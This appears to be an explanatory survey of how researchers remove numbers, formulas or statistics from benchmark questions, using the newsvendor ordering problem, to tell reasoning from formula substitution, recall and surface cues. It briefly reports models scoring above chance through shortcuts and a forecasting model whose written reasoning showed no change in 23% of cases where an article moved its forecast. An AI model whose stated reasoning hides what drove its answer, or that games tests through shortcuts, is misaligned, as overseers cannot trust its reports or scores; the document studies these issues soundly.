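# Removing task statistics from prompts to test whether language models reason or substitute into formulas

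## What a benchmark score mixes together, and why researchers remove inputs

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Many benchmark questions in statistics, science, business and school mathematics give every number that a known formula needs. A model can answer such a question by analysing the situation, or by recalling the formula and putting the numbers into it. Both methods earn the same mark, so to tell them apart, researchers remove some of the inputs (numbers, formulas or summary statistics), leave the rest of the question unchanged, and measure how accuracy changes. This practice, which can be called "stripping", has no settled name, and its results are spread across several research literatures.

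### The newsvendor problem

A seller buys a product for 3 francs a unit and sells it for 12. The seller can order only once, before the season starts, and cannot return unsold units, which are then worthless. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. How many units should the seller order to make the most profit on average?

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller faces it every morning. The figures come from an experiment with business students in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000). Experimenters have since given the same figures to language models.

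The answer comes from considering one extra unit at a time. If the extra unit sells, the seller gains 12 − 3 = 9 francs. If it does not, the seller loses the 3 francs it cost. Let F be the probability that demand falls short of that unit. On average the unit then brings in 9 × (1 − F) − 3 × F francs, which is positive as long as F is below 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. So the seller should go on adding units until there is a 75% chance that the next one will stay on the shelf. With demand spread evenly over 300 values, that point comes after 0.75 × 300 = 225 units. (Strictly, the 226th unit adds exactly nothing, so 225 and 226 tie, at an expected profit of 1,017 francs. The literature gives 225.)

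The critical ratio is 0.75, which is the cost of ordering one unit too few divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of ordering one too many. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language models as inventory managers, uses the same two costs under their standard names in the field, underage and overage.

### The steps behind an answer

Someone who works the problem through has to understand the situation, choose a formula that fits it, find the formula's inputs in the text, substitute them and calculate. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar models from research on school mathematics, in which a pupil first builds a picture of the situation from the text and then turns that picture into mathematics. In "direct translation", a known shortcut, the pupil skips the picture and goes straight from numbers and keywords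 to an equation.

A grader who sees only "225" cannot tell which of these steps the solver took. A solver could calculate the expected profit for all 300 possible orders and pick the order with the highest, without using the critical ratio. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of frontier science benchmarks, lists such ways to reach a correct result, including searching numerically, trying every candidate, extending a pattern from a few small cases, guessing the form of a formula and fitting its constants, and guessing an answer and checking that it works. One of the study's prompts forbids all of these and instructs the model to say it cannot solve the problem rigorously if it finds no proper derivation. Whether using such a method is a fault depends on what the question was meant to test. Comparing all 300 orders requires a correct understanding of how profit arises, arguably more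 than using the ratio formula does.

Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, all far behind today's models, over 15 rounds with feedback after each. Their average orders were 182, 176 and 148, respectively. The models' explanations suggested different kinds of error. In some, the model calculated the right quantity but then ordered a different one, citing risk or balance. In one response, LLaMA-8B got the critical ratio wrong, at 0.25, and then wrongly multiplied it by the average demand of 150.5. When the experimenters included the formula in the prompt, GPT-4o's orders became nearly perfect, but GPT-4's orders drifted further from the best order over the rounds when the unit cost was 9. Even GPT-4o's improvement could have two explanations, because including the formula supplies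 knowledge and also gives the model a hint about the kind of answer the experimenters want.

People show the same gap between having a formula and using it. The students in Schweitzer and Cachon's first experiment ordered 177 units on average, when the best order was 225. A second group averaged 187, though all of them had studied the newsvendor problem and its optimal order in a course the year before. When the cost was raised to 9 francs, which lowered the best order to 75, both groups ordered far too much. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran 11 language models through this experiment, none of them in a dedicated reasoning mode. Nine ordered too little in the first case and too much in the second, as people did, although the prompts set profit as the goal. A model that orders 177 may therefore be reproducing human behavior from its training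 data, so the order doesn't show that the model was unable to calculate 225.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests newer models on a task whose prompt gives four hypotheses, their equal starting probabilities, an observed value, and the mean and variance under each hypothesis. The model has to calculate how probable each hypothesis is after the observation. With reasoning switched off, Gemma-4-31B-it identified the most probable hypothesis but got the probabilities wrong. With reasoning on, it set out the structure of the problem, stated the formula and reached the exact result. Across models, the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off when the reasoning budget ran out, and the paper calls the conceptual part of such problems "essentially solved". If so, another high score on questions of this type would add little information. It is still unclear how much the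 prompt helps the models by supplying the formula's inputs.

### Closed-form shortcuts, surface cues and recall

The quantities in a prompt from which a solver can compute the answer are its task statistics. In the newsvendor question they are the cost, the price, the zero value of leftovers and the range of demand. A question has a closed-form shortcut when its answer is a fixed function of its task statistics. Here, with demand running from 1 to N, the function is

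order = N × (price − cost) / price.

"Fixed" means that the same expression works for every question of the type and only the values change, so a solver who has the expression doesn't need to analyze the situation further. This shortcut is a property of the question, and a particular solver may or may not take it. Formula substitution means taking the shortcut by recalling the formula, putting the stated quantities into it and calculating.

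In the simplest case, the function just copies its input. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested how 16 language models judge probabilities in described scenarios. When the scenario stated the base rate (how often such an outcome generally occurs), every model reported it without error. When the models had to infer the probability, all 16 were biased, 14 towards optimism and two towards pessimism. Testing only scenarios with stated base rates would have missed these biases, which is a clear reason to remove such inputs.

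A closed-form shortcut differs from a surface cue, which is a feature of wording or layout that predicts the answer but is irrelevant to the problem. For example, if the right order in a set of multiple-choice newsvendor questions were always the second-largest option, a model could learn to pick it without looking at the prices. The formula gives the right order because it accounts for how the cost and price affect the seller's profit.

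Recall is a third process, in which a model reproduces an answer or solution from its training data. The problem with 12 francs, 3 francs and a demand of 1 to 300 has been in print with its answer since 2000, so it may well be in the training data of a model trained on much of the world's text.

Changing a number in a question distinguishes recall from substitution. If the cost rises from 3 francs to 4, the critical ratio falls to 8/12 and the best order to 200. A model that substitutes into the formula will give 200, while one that recalls the original answer will give 225, which is now wrong. Changing the story also tests for recall. Strohmaier and colleagues took 20 published questions from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and worried that models had seen them in training, so they wrote 20 parallel questions with the same mathematical core in a different setting. OpenAI's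 o3 solved all 40 on every attempt. This is evidence that its score didn't come from remembering the particular texts. It doesn't show whether o3 used formula substitution, which works in any setting as long as the question includes the needed numbers.

An expert's justified use of a formula is the hardest thing to distinguish from a shortcut. On the original question, an experienced buyer and a solver who only associates the word "newsvendor" with the short formula would both write 300 × 9/12 and answer 225. Their answers would differ if the supplier took back leftovers at 2 francs each. An unsold unit would then cost the seller only 1 franc, so the critical ratio would become 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and the best order would be 270. The buyer knows that the short formula holds only when leftovers are worthless and would switch to the general one, (price − cost)/(price − salvage value), while the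 other solver would answer 225 again.

### Whether choosing the formula is already reasoning

One fair objection is that choosing the right formula also takes reasoning. A question about francs and unsold stock may not mention a critical ratio, so a solver has to recognise that ordering too much and ordering too little have different costs, that leftovers are worth nothing, that there will be no second order, and that the goal is to maximise average profit. Schweitzer and Cachon list fashion buying, factory capacity for a computer that will soon be obsolete, and the purchase of insurance among the problem's applications. Much of what a course in the subject teaches is how to recognise the structure these cases share. Looking up a formula is not usually held against an engineer either, since it lets people use reasoning that someone has already done. By this standard, a model that answers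 225 has done better than the average business student who had been taught the lesson.

Much of this is right, and "mere substitution" is a poor name for choosing the right formula out of hundreds from a description. But some questions require much less choosing than others. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used first tells the model that it is taking part in a newsvendor decision experiment. It then gives the price, the cost and the zero salvage value in a line labeled as key information, followed by the distribution of demand. This wording nearly identifies the formula and also supplies its inputs, so a model tested on a benchmark of such prompts gets credit for a choice it hardly had to make.

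If every question in a set has a formula that fits, the set doesn't test whether a model can detect a formula that doesn't fit, even if choosing the right formula is hard. In a classic problem from mathematics education, which Strohmaier and colleagues retell, a man buys four 2.5-metre planks and wants to know how many 1-metre planks he can get from them. Dividing the total length by the length of a piece gives ten, but the right answer is eight, because two half-metre offcuts don't make a plank. If the problem were about water instead of wood, ten would be correct. The numbers and the operation are the same in both cases, so only the situation shows whether the division is valid.

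The other gap is that a question with every input in place doesn't test whether a model notices when one is missing. If the newsvendor question left out what the seller pays, no single order quantity would be right, and a competent person would say so. A solver who understands why 9/(9 + 3) is the right ratio knows which facts it depends on, so they can tell when one is missing. Someone who knows only the formula may also notice, or may substitute whatever number is at hand.

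### Earlier tests with part of the question missing

Researchers were testing systems on parts of questions before the current language models existed. In 2018, three research groups did this with the neural networks of the time. Their measure, the accuracy of a model that sees only part of each question, became known as a partial-input baseline.

Two of the groups worked on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the Stanford inference dataset correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. The classifier could do this because the paid workers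 who wrote a hypothesis for each label had fallen into habits. For contradictions, they often added a negation such as "nobody". For sentences that followed from the premise, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or left out a number. Neutral sentences tended to be longer. The group then tested three leading models, and the best scored 93% on the questions the classifier got right and 73% on the rest. Some of that gap may reflect legitimate knowledge, since some of the questions the classifier got right test whether a model knows, for example, that a dog is an animal.

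In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and, on six, scored higher than always guessing the most common label would. On one dataset, their model scored 86.6% without seeing the premises, while the best published result for models that saw them was 80.6%. They also noted that a model that answers from background knowledge of the world is arguably showing part of what it means to understand language, unlike a model that has learned irregularities in how a dataset was written.

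In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran existing models unchanged on data with one part made useless, for instance by pairing passages with random questions. One test, made from children's books, asks the model to fill in a missing word after reading twenty sentences of a story. A model supplied missing verbs correctly 55.7% of the time from the question alone and 52.5% with the story as well. On other datasets, scores fell sharply without the full input. On SQuAD, which asks questions about encyclopaedia paragraphs, a model scored 79.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when given the full input, 4.0 with only the question, and 14.8 with only the passage. Kaushik and Lipton asked everyone who publishes a dataset to report such figures, but suspected that few would volunteer them because unflattering baselines make a paper harder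 to publish.

Researchers still use the technique. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that automated systems did better than random guessing without the passage, and proposed the method as a way for test writers to measure how well candidates could do using general knowledge. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again uses models given only the hypothesis. Strohmaier and colleagues recount a similar result in arithmetic, where models correctly answered between 60% and 80% of the word problems in two older collections after researchers deleted the question and left only the story and its numbers. The problems were so predictable that the models could infer the right calculation from the numbers.

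Schoolteachers had seen this behaviour long before. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (IREM de Grenoble, 1980) describes how a group at a French institute for mathematics teaching gave 97 pupils, aged about seven to nine, this problem: "A boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" Of these pupils, 76 calculated an age from the two numbers. With a wider set of such problems, 127 of 171 pupils in the same school years took the absurd question seriously, as did 23 of 118 in the two years above. Researchers have since given the captain problem to language models too.

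The teachers warned against concluding that the children paid no attention to content. In one class of 28, nine pupils said they could not do a problem about a captain whose sheep fall overboard, but then answered 28 when asked the age of a teacher with seven rows of four tables in her classroom. Another pupil, given 125 sheep, 5 dogs and a shepherd of unknown age, considered adding and subtracting, decided that 130 and 120 were too old for a shepherd, and chose division, which gave 25. These children checked whether the result was plausible, but not whether the numbers were relevant to the question. One child, told about ten red pencils in a pocket and asked his own age, said 20. When the teacher pointed out that he knew he was not 20, he agreed, but said it was the teacher's fault for not giving him the right numbers.

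## Ways of removing inputs, and what counts as a right answer afterwards

Removing information from a question can change what counts as a right answer. Without its demand range, the newsvendor question has no numerical answer, and a model that says 225 is guessing. But 225 is still correct if the question omits only a formula that the solver should already know. A question that still has one right answer after the removal is a determinate item, and one whose original answer can no longer be derived is an indeterminate item. The two kinds need separate scores because a model that keeps answering 225 is right on the determinate version and wrong on the indeterminate one.

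The five designs described here all start from the original newsvendor question, with a cost of 3 francs, a price of 12, demand from 1 to 300 and a best order of 225.

### Deleting the demand range

Suppose a researcher deletes the sentence about demand and leaves the rest. The critical ratio is still 0.75, so the seller should order the 75th percentile of demand, which is just enough to have a 75% chance of meeting all demand. That is 225 units if demand runs from 1 to 300 and 75 units if it runs from 1 to 100, and the remaining text doesn't give the range.

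Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such items formally. They write F(P, Q) for the set of answers that resolve a question Q and follow logically from the premises P. Removing a premise creates a missing-premise problem if F(P, Q) contained exactly one answer before the removal but does not afterwards. For the newsvendor item, the set contains 225 before the removal and no number afterwards. However, "order the 75th percentile of demand" does follow from the remaining premises, and if researchers accept that as resolving the question, the item still has one right answer. Researchers therefore have to decide what kind of answer they want before calling an item indeterminate.

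Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort replies to incomplete questions into five kinds and give each a value, which they use as a reward in training. For the newsvendor question without its range, the values would be:

- −1 for "225" with no comment, which they call silent hallucination
- −0.3 for "225, assuming that demand runs up to 300", an explicit assumption
- 0.3 for abstention, which means saying that the question can't be answered from what is given
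- 0.6 for "order the 75th percentile of demand", a conditional formulation
- 1 for asking what the seller knows about demand, or active elicitation

It is debatable whether asking for the missing information should rank above giving a conditional answer. Tong and colleagues put asking first because it is the most direct way to get the information. But in a one-off test nobody will reply, and a conditional answer gives the seller everything the text supports.

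Fan and colleagues use a simpler rule, counting a reply as abstention if it points out the missing premise and either declines to answer or asks for more information. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. On one set of unanswerable word problems, a model trained to say "I don't know" scored 95.2 for refusals, and a model that Tong and colleagues had trained on their five values scored 91.3. On the five-value scale, the first model scored 45.7 and the second 51.5, though the second had an advantage because it was trained on that scale.

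Other deletions also leave the newsvendor question without a numerical answer. Deleting only the words "equally likely" leaves every number in the prompt, but the best order also depends on the shape of the demand distribution. Liu and colleagues kept the same costs and fitted other shapes to the same range, and the best order was 184 for a bell-shaped distribution and 165 for a skewed one. A researcher can also delete the goal. A seller who wants the highest average profit should order 225 units, while one who never wants to turn a customer away should order 300. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), a benchmark of incomplete mathematics problems, treats missing goals and missing premises as separate categories.

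### Deleting a formula or constant that the solver should know

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues printed the solution in the prompt. It said to order the quantity q for which F(q) = (p − c)/p, where p is the price, c is the cost and F(q) is the probability that demand is at most q. They added that F(q) = (q − a)/(b − a) when demand is spread evenly from a to b. These are supplied formulas, which a competent solver could be expected to know. Deleting them removes no fact about this particular seller, so the answer is still 225. (The printed version treats units as divisible and gives 225.25, which is one reason to allow some tolerance in grading.)

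Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this design on a larger scale in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They deleted formulas or standard constants from 169 of the 436 textbook calculation problems in their benchmark. They accept any number within 5% of the reference answer, which for the newsvendor would mean any order from 214 to 236.

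What a solver should be expected to know is a matter of judgement. Someone who has forgotten the critical ratio can work it out by weighing the gain from one extra unit against the loss, but some other formulas can't be worked out by reasoning. One of Ran and colleagues' questions names a 1986 formula for the sea spray that wind throws into the air, but doesn't print it. The formula is empirical, so a solver who doesn't remember its coefficients and exponents can't derive them.

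Deleting a formula from the prompt also doesn't stop a model from using it. In *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025), models had to solve a version of the newsvendor problem by numerical search, with a budget of 1,000 trials. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both used the known closed-form solution to guide their searches. Deleting the formula tests whether a model can supply it, but the model may then substitute into it.

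### Replacing the range with past sales

Real sellers rarely know the distribution of demand, but they have sales records. A researcher can replace the stated range of demand with, say, 30 weeks of sales figures, so that the solver has to estimate the distribution.

The figures have to reflect demand, not just sales. If a shop stocks 150 units and 200 customers want one, its records show sales of 150. *LLM-SAA* (2026), which tests whether language models can estimate distributions for decisions, uses 30 weeks of sales of 300 trouser products from the retailer H&M. The researchers first removed products that had run out of stock or had sudden discounts. Instead of a product's sales record, the model is given its name, type and colour, along with the average and spread of demand for 100 other products. It has to predict the average and spread of demand for the product described.

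A competent estimate can miss 225. If demand is spread evenly from 1 to 300, the 75th percentile of 30 weekly figures will differ from 225 by nearly 20 units on average. A grader who accepts only orders within 5% of 225 would reject more than half of these estimates. A solver who knows that demand is evenly spread can do better by estimating the top of the range from the largest figure. So the item has one right answer only if the prompt says which method to use; otherwise, the researchers need to accept a range.

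Researchers could instead score the profit that an order would earn. Liu and colleagues report a measure of this kind as well as the distance from the best order. But profit changes little near the best order. In the original question, the best order is 225 units, which earns 1,017 francs on average. The 177 units that Schweitzer and Cachon's students ordered would earn 970. A model could order 150 units, roughly the average demand, without considering the costs and still earn 903 francs, so a score of 89% of the best possible profit would be poor.

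### Replacing numbers with symbols

If the prompt says that demand runs from 1 to N, the right answer becomes an expression, 0.75N, which the seller rounds up when it isn't a whole number. If the prompt also replaces the price and cost with the letters p and c, the answer is N(p − c)/p.

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests abstract formulation, or turning a described situation into the right mathematical expression before calculating anything. It uses four versions of each problem. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The original version asks how much she earned, which is $10. The second asks only for the value of 12 × (50/60). The third keeps the story and its numbers but asks for the expression instead of the result. The fourth replaces the numbers with variables, so Weng earns $x an hour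 and works for y minutes, and the right answer is x × (y/60).

Replacing every number in the newsvendor problem with a symbol removes the arithmetic, but it also makes the right answer the textbook formula itself, which a model can recall whole. Symbols therefore make it harder to rule out recall when a problem has a famous formula. The problem about Weng's wages has no named formula, so a model is more likely to have to build the expression from the story.

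Grading is also harder, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as N − Nc/p and N(p − c)/p. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge the symbolic answers, and it agreed with people on 94% of 120 samples. A difference of a few points between versions could therefore come from the grader. For expressions with numbers, they avoided this problem by using SymPy, an algebra program.

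### Asking only for a direction

A researcher can delete the range, state that demand is symmetric around its average, and ask whether the seller should order more or less than the average. The average is then also the 50th percentile. The critical ratio of 0.75 is above 0.5, so the seller should order more. The same answer is correct whenever the price is more than twice the cost.

The prompt has to keep the word "symmetric", because without it the best order can be far below average demand even when the price is four times the cost. For example, if demand is 10 units on nine days out of ten and 1,000 on the tenth, average demand is 109, but the best order is the 75th percentile, which is 10.

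Guessing gives the right direction half the time. A model could also score well by always saying "more" if most questions in the set describe profitable goods, so a fair set has as many low-margin items as high-margin ones. The design is still useful because it separates a wrong amount from a wrong direction. In the 9-franc version, where the best order is 75, Liu and colleagues' three models ordered between 158 and 175 units on average, above the average demand of 150.5. Schweitzer and Cachon's students averaged 134, which is also too many but is correctly below average demand.

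### The five designs compared

| Design | Is there still one right answer? | Right answer | Grading rule | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the demand range | No single number | Abstain, ask for the range, or "order the 75th percentile of demand" | Sort replies by type; a bare number is wrong | Noticing that an input is missing |
| Delete a supplied formula or constant | Yes | 225 | Number within a set tolerance | Recalling or deriving the formula |
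| Replace the range with past sales | Only if the prompt fixes the method | An estimate of the 75th percentile | Accepted range of orders, or profit compared with a simple baseline | Estimating inputs from data |
| Replace numbers with symbols | Yes | About 0.75N, or N(p − c)/p | Any equivalent expression | Abstract formulation |
| Ask only for a direction | Yes, if demand is symmetric | Order above the mean | Exact match, with chance at 50% | Relating costs to the decision without calculating an amount |

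Each design supports a different conclusion about the model, so researchers should choose one according to the skill they want to test.

### How to build a stripped question

The first step is to find the smallest set of inputs that the answer depends on. *QuestBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models ask for the right missing fact, calls a set of unknowns sufficient if knowing their values determines the answer. A question can have several smallest sufficient sets. The best newsvendor order, for example, depends on the price and cost only through their ratio. If a prompt gives the price, the cost and a 75% margin, deleting the cost removes no information, because the solver can calculate it from the price and the margin.

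An input can also matter in general but not for particular values of the other inputs. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes such cases as shortcuts that exist for specific target values. If the seller paid 13 francs for a unit that sells for 12, the right order would be zero whatever the demand, so deleting the demand range would not change the answer.

For word problems without a standard formula, Tong and colleagues have a model write the solution as a graph that links each step to the conditions it depends on. They then choose a condition that lies on the path to the answer.

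The next step is to delete the input while changing as little else as possible. Ran and colleagues' edits made their problems 12 words shorter at the median. Tong and colleagues also rewrite the incomplete problem so that it reads naturally. This makes the missing input less obvious, but the new wording could then cause a change in accuracy. If a rewrite is unavoidable, the intact version should get the same new wording.

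Then the researcher has to check whether a solver can recover the deleted input from elsewhere, such as the rest of the text. Liu and colleagues gave their models the actual demand after each round, so deleting the range from that experiment would soon turn it into a test of estimation from past data.

Answer options can also reveal a missing input. If the options are 75, 150, 225 and 300, a solver who knows the critical ratio may guess that 300 is the top of the range and choose 225. Ran and colleagues measured how much options help in general, using 670 questions from an earlier atmospheric science benchmark. After they corrected for guessing and left out questions with faulty answer keys, models scored 12 to 27 points higher when choosing from four options than when calculating the answer. In some responses, the model calculated a wrong value, wrote that it wasn't among the options, and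 chose the nearest one.

General knowledge is the third source, and the right check for it depends on the design. Researchers want the solver to use general knowledge to recover a deleted formula, but recalling a deleted demand range from memory invalidates the test. Researchers who plan to delete the range should therefore change the well-known story and numbers first.

An independent solver should then try the stripped question. Ran and colleagues kept a deletion only if a model recovered the original answer from the stripped text, a separate audit confirmed that the problem's own data were intact, and a model from a second developer reproduced the answer. They reversed any edit that made a problem ambiguous. Two of the models they evaluated had also helped to verify problems, so the solvers were not fully independent of the test. When a problem had no textbook answer, it entered the benchmark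 only if those models could solve it, which favours them.

Indeterminate items need the opposite check, that the remaining text does not settle the answer. A solver's failure is weak evidence of this, because a better solver might succeed. Stronger evidence is two ways of filling the gap that fit the remaining text and give different answers, such as demand up to 300 and demand up to 100. Fan and colleagues took questions with two or three numerical conditions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and deleted one condition at random. People then removed the questions that were still solvable, which left 582. Tong and colleagues used a model to check most of their items and compared its verdicts with those of experts on 556 candidates. The model agreed with the experts 93.0% of the time, but about one in 18 of the items it passed as unanswerable should have failed (a precision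 of 94.4%). That error rate may be tolerable in training data, but for their 274-item test set they had three experts check the items.

Finally, the researcher decides whether the prompt permits abstention. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, gave small models school problems with a sentence missing. Qwen2.5-3B detected the gap in 28.0% of them with an ordinary prompt and 81.5% when the prompt warned that information might be missing. The first figure measures the model's default behavior, while the second is closer to what it can do. A test also needs intact questions with the same warning, because otherwise a model that always abstained would get full marks. Fan and colleagues measured abstention on both versions of their GSM8K questions for this reason.

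If the prompt forces an answer, the researcher needs to know how accurate a solver could be without the missing input. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted the probabilities from yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and compared accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. The better comparison is with the floor, the best accuracy a solver could reach through legitimate use of the remaining text, which can be above chance. Suppose a newsvendor question leaves out the cost of a winter coat and asks whether to order above or below average demand. A solver who knows that such coats usually sell for well over twice their cost will be right more than half the time.

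### Controls

Any deletion changes a prompt's length and wording, and either could affect the answer. To control for this, an experimenter can delete irrelevant text of the same length. The newsvendor prompt could include the sentence "The shop stands on a corner opposite the entrance to the railway station", which has 13 words, as many as "Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300." If deleting the sentence about the station lowers accuracy as much as deleting the one about demand, the drop is little evidence that the model needed the range.

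Clarke and colleagues ran causal questions 100 times each on GPT-5.2, then 100 more times with a single token (a word or part of a word) removed. On one question the model was right every time, but with "hard" cut from "hard-working" it was wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question it was right only 8% of the time, and several equally trivial deletions raised that to nearly 100%. An experimenter who had deleted only one word, and chosen it because it looked important, could easily have misread either result.

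A second control is to change a number instead of deleting it, as in the test for recall, so that the prompt keeps its form. Ran and colleagues made five such variants of each of 346 problems and recalculated the answers. They also wrote 67 "traps", which change one condition so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. They recorded that wrong answer in advance so they could tell whether a model fell into the trap or failed for another reason.

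The wrong answer has to fall outside the grader's tolerance around the right one. A refund of 2 francs on each leftover unit raises the newsvendor's best order from 225 to 270, so a grader with a 5% tolerance rejects 225. With a refund of half a franc, the best order is 235, and the same grader would accept 225 from a model that had ignored the refund.

Restoring the deleted input shows whether its absence caused the failure. Qiu and colleagues do this in conversation, supplying the missing sentence when a model responds that something is missing, and the model then tries again. With the warning in its prompt, Qwen2.5-3B detected 81.5% of the gaps but solved only 54.9% of the problems, so in at least a quarter of cases it had the complete problem and still failed. The conversation format may explain some of these failures, because models tend to do worse when information arrives over several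 turns. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average drop of 30%. Putting the sentence back in its original place and starting a new conversation avoids this complication.

The last control is to rerun the unedited prompts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and some answers will change after an edit even if the edit had no effect. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used this control in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles, to find out which articles influenced its forecasts and whether its written reasoning reflected that influence.

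They used 354 questions that each came with at least one article. For each question, they made one prompt per article, with that article removed and the others renumbered, and one prompt with no articles. They also reran the 354 original prompts through the same process. The model answered every prompt three times, and they averaged its stated probabilities. They measured an article's effect as the difference between the average with all the articles and the average without that one. This gave 1,303 pairs to compare.

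They measured changes in the reasoning against ordinary variation too. To estimate that variation, they compared the three explanations from each unedited prompt with one another, using the overlap of words and of character sequences. They then compared those explanations with the ones written after the deletion, and counted a change in reasoning only when the difference was larger than the ordinary variation. In 460 pairs the forecast moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning showed no change by this measure.

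The forecasts themselves had less protection from noise, because the 0.05 threshold is the same for every question. If the stated probability on a question has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, two averages of three answers will differ by more than 0.05 about half the time, even when the prompts are identical. Some of the 460 movements may therefore be random, and in those cases an unchanged explanation would not be a fault. More reruns per prompt would reduce this problem. All the deletions for one question are also compared with the same three unedited answers, so if those answers were unusual, every article for that question would look influential. Sarfati and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of individual pairs.

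## What a change in accuracy can and cannot show

Even when sampling noise and faulty deletions are ruled out, the meaning of a change in accuracy depends on whether the stripped questions still have right answers. Removing the range of demand makes a question indeterminate, so a model that still answers 225 must be getting the number some other way, and high accuracy on such items counts against it. Removing a printed formula leaves the question determinate, so high accuracy counts in the model's favour because it has managed without the help.

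### The two arguments

The argument from indeterminate items has three premises:

1. Nobody can derive the original answers without the deleted inputs.
2. Legitimate use of the remaining text gives an accuracy no higher than the floor.
3. The model's accuracy is higher than the floor.

If a model still scores above chance without the statistics needed to answer a question, it gets some of its answers by another route, such as recall or a surface cue. Clarke and colleagues deleted the probabilities from yes-or-no questions on cause and effect and expected accuracy to fall to 50%. The models scored 11 to 21 points higher, and Clarke and colleagues concluded that the models were exploiting shortcuts.

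The argument from determinate items has two premises:

1. The deletion blocked formula substitution and nothing else.
2. Accuracy fell.

Part of the earlier score therefore came from substitution. When Ran and colleagues deleted supplied formulas and constants from their textbook problems, the strongest model they compared lost 1.8 points and a much smaller one lost 18.5. By this argument, far more of the smaller model's score came from the supplied formulas.

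In both arguments the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises may be false and people may misread the conclusion. The test can expose recall and many surface cues, because they work without the deleted numbers. It can't distinguish reasoning from formula substitution, since both predict that accuracy on indeterminate items will fall to the floor, though passing the test this way is commonly misread as evidence of reasoning. A model that turns every newsvendor question into 300 × 9/12, with no grasp of the seller's situation, gets stuck when the range is deleted, just as an expert does.

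### When the floor is higher than chance

Researchers often take chance as the floor, which is right only if the remaining text is no help at all. Suppose that 20% of the yes-or-no questions in a set have answers that don't depend on the deleted numbers. (One might ask whether to stock a product that costs more than customers will pay, where the answer is "no" whatever the demand.) A perfect reasoner gets all of these right and half of the others:

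0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60.

If a model scores 65%, its excess is 5 points over the 60% that a perfect reasoner would score. Comparing it with chance, which is 50%, would give 15 points, but a perfect reasoner would also score 10 of those.

Even the 5 points are a minimum, because they rest on the assumption that the model got every answerable question right. If it did, it got (0.65 − 0.20)/0.80 = 56% of the unanswerable ones right. If it got only 80% of the answerable questions right, it needed 61% of the unanswerable ones to reach the same total. A model can even use a shortcut and score below the floor. If it got half of the answerable questions and 60% of the unanswerable ones right, it would score 58%. Scoring the questions whose answers depend on the deleted numbers separately from the rest solves this problem.

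Chance can be the wrong comparison even when every answer depends on the deleted number. For example, a set of questions might give the share of weeks in which each of two shops sold out, and ask whether shop B sold out more often than shop A. If the researcher deletes shop B's figure and shop A sold out in 90% of weeks, the answer is probably "no", because B's figure would have to be above 90% for it to be "yes". If every figure in the set is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the likelier answer is right 50% of the time when A's figure is 50%, and this rises evenly to 100% as A's figure approaches 0 or 100%. A solver that always chose the likelier answer would average 75%, even though nobody could answer the questions with certainty. Clarke and colleagues also expected 50% accuracy after two of their deletions that removed a single probability and left the others.

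Answer options raise the baseline accuracy by an amount that is harder to calculate. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open language models the options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy was clearly higher than always choosing the most common letter would give, by as much as 33 percentage points.

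They then tested possible explanations. To check for recall, they restored the question but made all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Almost none of the advantage remained. They also had each model write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. They examined 50 cases in which LLaMA-2, the largest of the four models, chose the right option this way. In 43 of them, the options could answer the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original.

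Newer models do this more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a benchmark of school science. The researchers also read samples of the models' written reasoning. When a model had tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

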